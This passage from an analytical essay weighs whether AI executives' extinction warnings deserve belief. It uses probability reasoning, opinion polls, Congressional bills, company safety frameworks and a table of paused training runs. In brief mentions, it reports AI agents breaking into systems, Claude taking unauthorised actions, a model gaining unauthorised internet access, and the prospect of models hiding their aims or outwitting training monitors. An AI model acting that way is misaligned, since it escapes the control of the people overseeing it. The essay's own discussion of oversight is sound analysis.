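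If a speaker would warn just as often whether or not the danger was real, a listener who put the danger at 10 per cent before the warning should stay at 10 per cent. A conflict of interest can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it normally can't turn the warning into evidence against the danger. The warning should lower the listener's estimate only if the speaker would warn more often when there was no danger. This is hard to make sense of, because a company leader who wanted rules or publicity would want them at least as much if the danger were real.

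A warning can also be worthless because the speaker is ignorant. The example assumes that the speaker has some idea whether the danger is serious. Hassabis said that nobody knew how large the risk was, and an honest speaker who is guessing may warn just as often when the danger is minor as when it is serious.

Several warnings are stronger evidence when the speakers reached their views independently. If the three chiefs had done so, three warnings from which the speakers profit would together raise the listener's belief to 47 per cent, as much as one costly warning. But the three ran similar businesses and knew much the same arguments, so whatever might lead one of them to warn without good reason could easily lead the others to do the same. In the extreme case, their three signatures are no stronger evidence than one.

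### Which column fits the three chiefs?

The signatures of May 2023 were closer to the kind of warning that benefits the speaker, mainly because signing required so little sacrifice. A false-warning rate of 0.4 still seems too high, given that Altman was warning about superhuman AI before OpenAI existed and that most heads of the technology giants did not warn at all. A rate of 0.2 would raise the listener's belief to about 31 per cent. The 0.2 is a guess, but some kinds of evidence could improve it.

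One test is whether a speaker gives the same warning to people he would rather not frighten, such as investors. Anthropic's prospectus for potential shareholders warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This warning was partly a disclaimer. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, but they rarely have grounds to sue over one it lists needlessly, so the warning went against Anthropic's interest less than it appears to.

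Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic expected fear to put investors off. That counts against the theory that it warns of extinction to attract their money, though a company raising $3 billion from enthusiasts may expect a different reaction from one selling shares to pension funds.

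Another test is whether a speaker keeps warning after he no longer wants what the warning was supposed to get him. In June 2026 Altman urged lawmakers not to require government approval before a model's release, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026). By September, he and Amodei were calling for a slowdown on safety grounds, according to a *MIT Technology Review* report summarised by Newsroom America. If Altman had warned in 2023 only to get a licensing scheme, he would have had little reason to keep warning.

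### Arguments and testimony

A conflict of interest matters only to the extent that the listener relies on the speaker's word. Anyone can inspect Altman's 2015 argument that a machine could wipe people out without being hostile, and its merit doesn't depend on his finances. But when Amodei reported to the Senate on biological weapons, listeners had to trust Anthropic's account of what it had found, because the details were secret.

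Medicine has long faced this problem because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, found that studies manufacturers had paid for were about 27 per cent more likely than others to report that the product worked. Regulators respond by asking for the data, rather than by assuming that the drugs are useless.

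Testimony from AI company leaders is most useful where outsiders cannot check it. Anyone can assess the general argument about loss of control, but only the companies see their unreleased models. A senator who ignored everything the leaders said because of their shareholdings would miss warnings from the people best placed to notice trouble early. Giving independent testers access to the models would reduce the need to trust the leaders.

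### Witnesses with less to sell

Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google, and Yoshua Bengio had no AI company to protect. Both had helped invent the methods they were now worried about, so their warnings reflected badly on their own careers, and they had some of Napolitano's advantage. Hinton told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and Bengio told the BBC he felt "lost" over his.

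Suppose a listener's estimate is 18 per cent after hearing from a chief executive. A further warning from a disinterested expert with a false-warning rate of 0.1 would raise it to 64 per cent if the two speakers had formed their views independently. In practice, the speakers' views were not entirely independent. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been Hinton's student, and researchers who worry about extinction tend to read one another. Professors may also have interests of their own, such as attention and research grants.

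A listener who gives extra weight to disinterested experts has to count the sceptics among them too. Like Bengio, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had no AI company to protect. She argued against him in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. Disagreement among disinterested experts is a good reason for uncertainty, and that reason does not depend on what Altman or Amodei owned.

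### Why insincerity is hard to prove

To show that a warning was insincere, a critic has to show that the speaker did not believe it, which is harder than showing that he gained from it or even that it was false. A speaker's conduct seldom makes clear what he believes. An executive who keeps building AI may think the danger is imaginary, or he may think that someone worse will build it if he stops. He may also have talked himself into whichever belief suits his business, in which case he is sincere but does not deserve much trust.

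Courts have occasionally used private papers to judge whether speakers believed their public claims. In 2006 an American federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the big cigarette companies had defrauded the public for decades. She relied heavily on internal documents in which staff acknowledged what the companies denied. The equivalent for the AI chiefs would be a message in which one of them privately dismissed the danger he was warning about in public. The emails that emerged from Musk's lawsuit include a 2015 message from Altman about building AI before Google did. In it he shows ambition and rivalry but does not treat the danger as a pretence.

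Altman's answer about his equity was easier to check than his beliefs, but even that answer is open to argument. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked a businessman under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied, truthfully, that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness means to mislead.

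Altman's statement "I have no equity in OpenAI" was true in a similarly narrow sense, although he may have thought the Y Combinator interest too small to mention. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported that his lawyers dismissed Molo's attacks as "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". A listener who thinks Altman was not fully honest about his finances can reasonably raise the false-warning rate for him, but has no reason to change it for Hinton. Raising Altman's rate from 0.2 to perhaps 0.4 would lower the resulting belief from 31 per cent to 18 per cent.

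## Did lawmakers and the public believe the warnings?

Accepting a warning can mean believing that the danger is real, trusting the person who gives the warning, or supporting the measure that person asks for. People may do one without the others. A homeowner may believe a builder's warning that the roof is about to fall in, but think the builder is a crook and hire someone else to fix it.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Congress had still not passed a law requiring a licence for advanced AI. By contrast, Blair failed to persuade the public about Iraq but won the vote he needed.

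### London and Brussels repeat the warning

On 24 May 2023, eight days after Altman testified to the Senate, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. In a joint statement, the four said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The joint statement committed the three executives to less than the extinction statement released six days later, since they said only that they had discussed such threats.

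Sunak read out the extinction statement in a speech that October, but told people not to lose sleep over the risk yet. He said that only the companies were testing the safety of their models, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". Even so, he refused to "rush to regulate". His government founded an AI Safety Institute that could test models but had no power to keep one off the market. He took the danger seriously, but adopted nothing like the licence that Altman had requested in Washington.

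Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, had read the same sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September, attributing it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". Kayser-Bril calls it an open letter by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes her sound more trusting of the companies than she was. She proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change, and urged the Parliament to finish the AI Act. Despite quoting a warning of extinction, she also offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers to train their models.

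Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on the subject, treat her speech as a sign that talk of catastrophe is "creating political lock-in effects". The speech shows that the sentence had reached the top of European politics, but not that the sentence changed the law, because the Parliament had already voted in June for rules on the models behind systems like ChatGPT. Their American examples are weaker, and include a Californian bill on catastrophic harm, which the governor vetoed, and Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump, who has since called the danger a hoax.

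### A licence that would have covered GPT-4

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the 2023 hearings, went further than Altman had asked. In early September 2023 they published a framework for a law. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the framework's five pillars were licensing by an independent body, legal liability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

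The senators' licensing plan covered developers of AI for risky uses such as facial recognition and developers of "sophisticated" general-purpose models, and it named GPT-4 as an example of such a model. Altman had proposed licensing but told the Senate that it was not meant for existing models. The senators adopted his proposal and applied it to a model he was already selling. They also included the right to sue that Hawley had proposed at the hearing.

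Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2023). He and Hawley did not get their licensing law. The AI policy database AGORA's entry, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), lists the framework only as a proposal. The Senate's leaders had other priorities. In May 2024 a bipartisan group led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence and left most questions about risk to the committees.

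Without waiting for Congress, President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report their training and safety tests to the government. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents special powers over industry. In terms of securitization theory, he used an exceptional power to impose a fairly ordinary reporting rule. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

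The bill Blumenthal and Hawley introduced that September replaced licensing with compulsory evaluation. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation, which Altman had never asked for.

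### Congress in 2026

The bill was still waiting for a vote a year later. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the two senators pressed for one in September 2026, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had said that their companies' products might threaten humanity's existence. In their letter, the senators wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" and that swarms of AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts". By their own account, then, an incident had convinced them of a danger to computer networks rather than to the species.

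Senator John Kennedy, who had asked Altman in 2023 to imagine AI killing everyone, was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate proposals. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer but none had reached the floor. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation".

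President Trump rejected the warnings. On 14 September he wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, and asked when anyone had seen the leaders of an industry call for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Senator Durbin had been impressed in 2023 that industry leaders were asking for regulation, but Trump found it suspicious.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

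- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check the models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It was the only one with a Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

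Congress had enacted none of them. The MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman requested in May 2023. Hashim and colleagues add that it would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law, and that a White House body called the SI Force had just given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Independent audits were one of the three rules Altman had suggested to Kennedy. The administration was therefore imposing something close to what Altman had proposed, even though its president calls the danger a hoax. Officials can have other reasons to inspect powerful models, such as computer security and competition with China, so their support for a measure is poor evidence that they believe the warning.

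### What people feared before the chiefs spoke

Much of the public's fear predated the three chiefs' warnings. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44 per cent of Americans said they worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. By January 2023 the figure was 55 per cent. In April 2023 YouGov asked about the end of the human race, and Ipsos finished a poll for Reuters on 15 May, the day before Altman testified. YouGov ran another poll in July for the AI Policy Institute, a new group that campaigns for stricter regulation.

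| Poll | Sample (United States) | What people were worried about or agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | 805 adults, by telephone | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 55% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults, online | AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 46% |
| Ipsos for Reuters, May 2023 | 4,415 adults, online | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% |
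| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 voters, online | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 76% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The two YouGov results are 30 points apart. Some of that gap may be because people changed their minds over three months in which the extinction statement made headlines. But "could eventually" is also a much weaker claim than "will", and one poll measured concern while the other measured belief. Monmouth and Quinnipiac, both university pollsters with no stake in AI policy, asked more similar questions about worry or concern. The rise from 55 to 73 per cent between their polls is therefore better evidence that fear has grown since early 2023, though it cannot show how much of the growth the company leaders caused.

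Many people also seem to have thought the risk of extinction worth reducing without expecting extinction to happen. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group whose funders also support work on AI risk, showed the extinction statement to 2,407 American adults and estimated that 59 per cent of the public agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. In a separate survey that spring, the group had found that only 22 per cent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years.

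Public trust in technology executives was already low. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82 per cent of voters did not trust them to regulate AI. That figure may be unreliable, because the sponsor wanted regulation and the respondents came from a panel that anyone can join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes such panels from its review of AI polls. It cites one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while the Pew Research Center got 3 per cent from a panel it had recruited at random. But Gallup, which also recruits at random, asked a similar question for Bentley University in May 2023 and found that 79 per cent trusted businesses not much or not at all to use AI responsibly, so the Institute's figure was probably about right.

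### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Critics of the company leaders had said that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data so that they could not later choose an analysis to get a favorable result.

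The researchers randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society such as bias and misinformation, or emphasised its benefits. Participants then rated their concern about various dangers. If the distraction theory were right, those who had read about catastrophe should have been less worried about bias or lost jobs than the others.

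In Hoes and Gilardi's study, headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not change their concern about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. The sample was large enough that the researchers would probably have noticed any sizeable drop in concern about present harms, though they could have missed a very small one.

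The experiments did not study legislators and journalists, the main targets of the critics' complaints. A person filling in a questionnaire can rate every danger as serious, but a Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has limited space. Reading a few headlines is also quite different from following months of news coverage. Hoes stated the conclusion modestly in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

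The experiments varied the message but not the speaker. To find out whether people discount a warning from a company, a researcher could show the same sentence to randomly assigned groups, attributing it to a chief executive for one group, a university professor for another and a government official for a third. The result would show whether people think the chief executive is promoting his company or speaking against his own interest, as the criminal who argued for stronger courts did.

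### Distrusting the speaker but not the warning

Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll covered all three kinds of acceptance. Besides the questions about survival and trust, Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 per cent said yes.

These figures set a minimum for how many people hold all three views. On survival, 27 per cent did not give the majority answer, compared with 26 per cent on trust and 14 per cent on standards. Even if these groups did not overlap, they would total 67 per cent, so at least 33 per cent of Americans must fear for human survival, distrust the companies' leaders and want independent standards. If the three answers were unrelated, the figure would be about 46 per cent. The combination is common, but the poll doesn't prove that a majority holds it.

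People who distrust the leaders do not necessarily think their warnings are fake. Politico polled more than 2,000 adults that same month, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 26 per cent thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. If the two polls are comparable, nearly half of Americans have little or no trust in these leaders but do not call the warnings a stunt. That position is reasonable, because someone may doubt that a company will put safety before profit and still think its chief executive means what he says about the danger.

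Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents to the Politico poll saw at least a moderate chance of advanced AI destroying humanity. The figure was 70 per cent among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent among Trump voters, most of whom evidently did not share the president's view that the danger was a hoax. Landymore overstates the poll's findings in concluding that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying". People who didn't call the warnings a stunt may think the leaders honest but mistaken, or have no opinion. Those who feared extinction in September 2026 also had plenty of other reasons to, including the news about rogue agents and the accusation by a researcher who had just left Anthropic that the company was "gambling with our lives".

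Most people's fears also differ somewhat from those of the extinction statement's best-known signatories. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. This order resembles the one Amodei gave the Senate in 2023, with misuse ahead of loss of control.

### Did the public want stricter rules than the chiefs did?

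In April 2023, YouGov found that 69 per cent of Americans supported the six-month pause that Altman rejected at the Senate hearing. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, without mentioning any who opposed it, so true support was probably lower. The public and Altman both supported a federal agency to regulate AI, which voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll favoured by 56 per cent to 14.

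Two years later the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults, which Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes. The Institute reported that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was proven safe and controllable. It had an interest in this result, which it published alongside its own statement calling for a prohibition on much the same terms. The pollster interviewed people online and recruited some of them by text message.

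The independent polls of 2026 found less drastic views. Politico found that 48 per cent favoured a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped. By then Amodei was calling for a slowdown too, with Altman's support. The largest group in Quinnipiac's poll therefore wanted roughly what Amodei and Altman wanted, and only those who chose to stop were clearly asking for more.

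A bigger difference concerns who should regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people most trusted independent experts from outside the government and the AI industry to do so. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in its poll wanted more regulation. In 2023, Altman had proposed a smaller role for independent experts, as auditors of companies licensed by a government agency.

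Broad support for AI rules has put little pressure on Congress so far. Americans ranked AI below inflation and the economy in Navigator Research's October poll, although a growing share wanted the president and Congress to make it a priority. Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to support. In an AP-NORC poll that month, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that they had little confidence in either party to manage it.

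## Did the companies act as if the danger were real?

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Altman wrote that there should be limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people. Landymore (2026) responded in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, "If only there was someone who could do something ..." Critics had been making the same objection since 2023, arguing that a man who believed his work might kill everyone would stop doing it.

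The objection assumes that stopping would make people safer. The three chiefs deny this.

### Why build it at all?

Amodei has given the fullest answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that a careful company at the front can therefore make the whole industry safer, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. But he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

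Altman and Brockman put more weight on the benefits. They write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and mention new treatments for disease and better defences against cyber attacks. Amodei has a personal reason to agree. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later (Amodei, 2026).

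The companies also argue that if one of them paused, its rivals would carry on. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, but that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

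Some people who reject these replies are as worried about extinction as anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei concedes a company can set an example without being in the lead. Anthropic could then keep much of its good influence while doing less to speed up its competitors. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so having everyone else copy them would not be enough.

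Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI, objects more to the argument about rivals. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he estimates that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so staying ahead would not provide enough time. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. He hopes that a pause would change rivals' behaviour, which the companies treat as fixed.

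Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the companies to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 would not help much if nobody knew where the edge was. "You need to stop the car!" he writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei would presumably answer that other companies are heading the same way and would handle the danger worse.

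The argument that rivals would build advanced AI anyway is true partly because all the rivals make it. When everyone at a football match is standing, a spectator who sits down alone sees less, so he may stay on his feet while honestly wishing that everyone would sit. But he should then be pleased when a steward tells the whole row to sit down. Likewise, a company that builds advanced AI only because others would should welcome rules that restrain them all, even if the rules cost it money. Its response to proposed rules is therefore a fairer test of its sincerity than its failure to stop.

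A company's action is better evidence that it believed the danger was real if the company had to give something up. Voluntary action is also better evidence, because a company that stops after an accident may only be repairing the damage. The evidence is stronger still if the company stuck to its decision once that became inconvenient.

### What they asked legislators for

On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the Senate to introduce AI licences, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's AI Act, but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. In June *Time* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and opposed treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default.

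The paper came before the warnings, and in the Senate Altman similarly distinguished existing models from future ones. He could consistently want one law and oppose another. But only the European law was close to passing, and OpenAI tried to soften it. OpenAI lobbied voluntarily, and it would have saved money if the lobbying had fully succeeded.

California's SB 1047 was a better test, because its main requirements were for future models. The 2024 bill would have required safety testing of many models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Google and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI said that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead, although no comparable federal bill was close to passing. Anthropic at first asked for changes. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then dropped a planned government oversight board in a revision that relied partly on Anthropic's advice, according to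 Ding. Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024), writing that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". That support is some evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously, because the law would have applied to it, but the company had first helped to soften the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

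The next Californian bill, SB 53, was mainly about transparency and so cost companies less. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it before it passed, but said it would have preferred a federal law. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had already made certain safety agreements with the federal government or the EU. By August 2026 OpenAI wanted to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor their models during training. OpenAI had just expanded its own monitoring during training, so the change might have cost its competitors more. Its announcement about SB 53 also covered its part in an Ohio project to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure.

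Altman did not keep up his request for licensing. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval like the European Union's. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, and he could have opposed a clumsy system while still supporting careful licensing. But the agency he had described in 2023 would also have approved powerful models in advance, and he did not tell Cruz that he still wanted one. His view was the same in June 2026. Congress never acted on his original request, so it placed no burden on OpenAI.

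OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anthropic funded opposing sides on AI regulation. In August 2025 Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped found Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state regulation of AI. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million of their own money that year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. The gift helped make Anthropic powerful enemies, but it was small for a company that announced $30 billion of new investment the same day. In April OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois about what should happen when AI causes a catastrophe, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*.

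### The bill Anthropic didn't publish

Anthropic's reputation for wanting strict rules suffered in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

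To block a model under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have had to prove its case in a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would have had to consider the harm that blocking the model might do. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety campaign group, pointed out that the bill did not require the same for the harm of leaving it on the market, and said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The evaluators would not have needed a licence and could have certified themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft might make dangerous models even harder to stop, because it would also prevent state legislatures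 and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

The imminence requirement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2023 admission that the worst scenarios might at first look like the best ones. If a model hid its aims, the government would have little proof of imminent danger to take to court. The requirement makes more sense when a model has just helped somebody plan an attack.

The draft can be explained without assuming that Anthropic was insincere. Hashim says it came from a company that had been targeted by "a capricious executive branch" and wanted to protect itself. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models for about three weeks. A company can fear extinction and also fear giving a hostile president the power to shut down its products. Hashim also found good provisions in the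 draft on security and on AI systems that do AI research.

Anthropic at first said the bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported. Within days it admitted that the wording about overriding state laws was "not precise enough". Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that federal law should be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. He also wanted compulsory tests by government agencies or organisations they had licensed, although the draft had left out licensing for evaluators. His proposals would place a heavier burden on Anthropic than the leaked version, but he made them after public criticism, and Congress has yet to receive a revised bill that would show whether the change is real.

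### A fifth of the computers

On 5 July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date". If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and 1,000 four years later, the team would still be entitled to only 20 units, or 2 per cent of the later total. Even so, a fifth of the company's 2023 computing power was a lot for research that would not lead to a product, and few companies had promised anything so specific.

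Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team after ten months. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, while safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to the promised share. OpenAI didn't keep the pledge, which was voluntary and would have been expensive. It moved the remaining staff to other groups and said that safety research would continue.

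In 2026 OpenAI did start devoting substantial computing power to monitoring its own models. Automated monitors now inspect what a model does while it trains with tools, and OpenAI estimates that they use about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models they watch. The Next Web reported the estimate in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The figure's similarity to the 2023 one is a coincidence. Monitoring can catch a model breaking into another computer, but the superalignment team was supposed to find out how to control a system that could outwit its monitors.

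### Do the safety frameworks bind anyone?

Each company has also published rules for itself. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. They share a basic design in which the company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, then tests its models for that ability and adds safeguards when a model gets close to having it.

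Anthropic made the most demanding promise. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute summarised it this way: if the company believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". This directly answers the "why build it?" objection, because it sets out when the company would stop.

Anthropic dropped the unconditional version in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy still provides for some delays, but they depend partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. Heidy Khlaaf, also of the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. That seems too harsh, since Anthropic had applied the policy's stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 the year before. But the old promise would have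 hurt Anthropic most in the situation Kaplan described, and Anthropic withdrew it as that situation approached. It had also changed an earlier commitment to define its next level of safeguards before training models that needed the current one.

OpenAI had already made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. This rule makes sense for a company that thinks its caution is useless on its own. But if every company adopts it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, which is the opposite of Amodei's race to the top.

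These documents have had some legal force since January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI wrote a separate document for its legal duties, and says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its voluntary Preparedness Framework will cover practices that go beyond those duties. A company can still legally weaken its own framework if it publishes the change and gives reasons.

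### Models held back and training runs paused

The companies have also sometimes held back a model or stopped training one.

| Date | Company | What it held back | Reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic | The first version of Claude | Worry about speeding up the field | About a year |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, from the public | Its skill at hacking | Two months, until a similar model with safeguards |
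| August 2026 | OpenAI | One kind of training for its latest models | A break-in by its agents and a more dangerous model on the way | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Around September 2026 | Anthropic | Some training and new product features | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Until each team met security criteria |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days |
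| November 2026 | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | No particular incident | At least six weeks |

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was the earliest case and may be the most impressive. It had a working version in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT, but used it for safety research and did not release it until March 2023, by which time the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Nobody forced Anthropic to wait, and OpenAI won most of the public's attention in the meantime. Anthropic could not have known how valuable that attention would be, so it may have given up more than it meant to.

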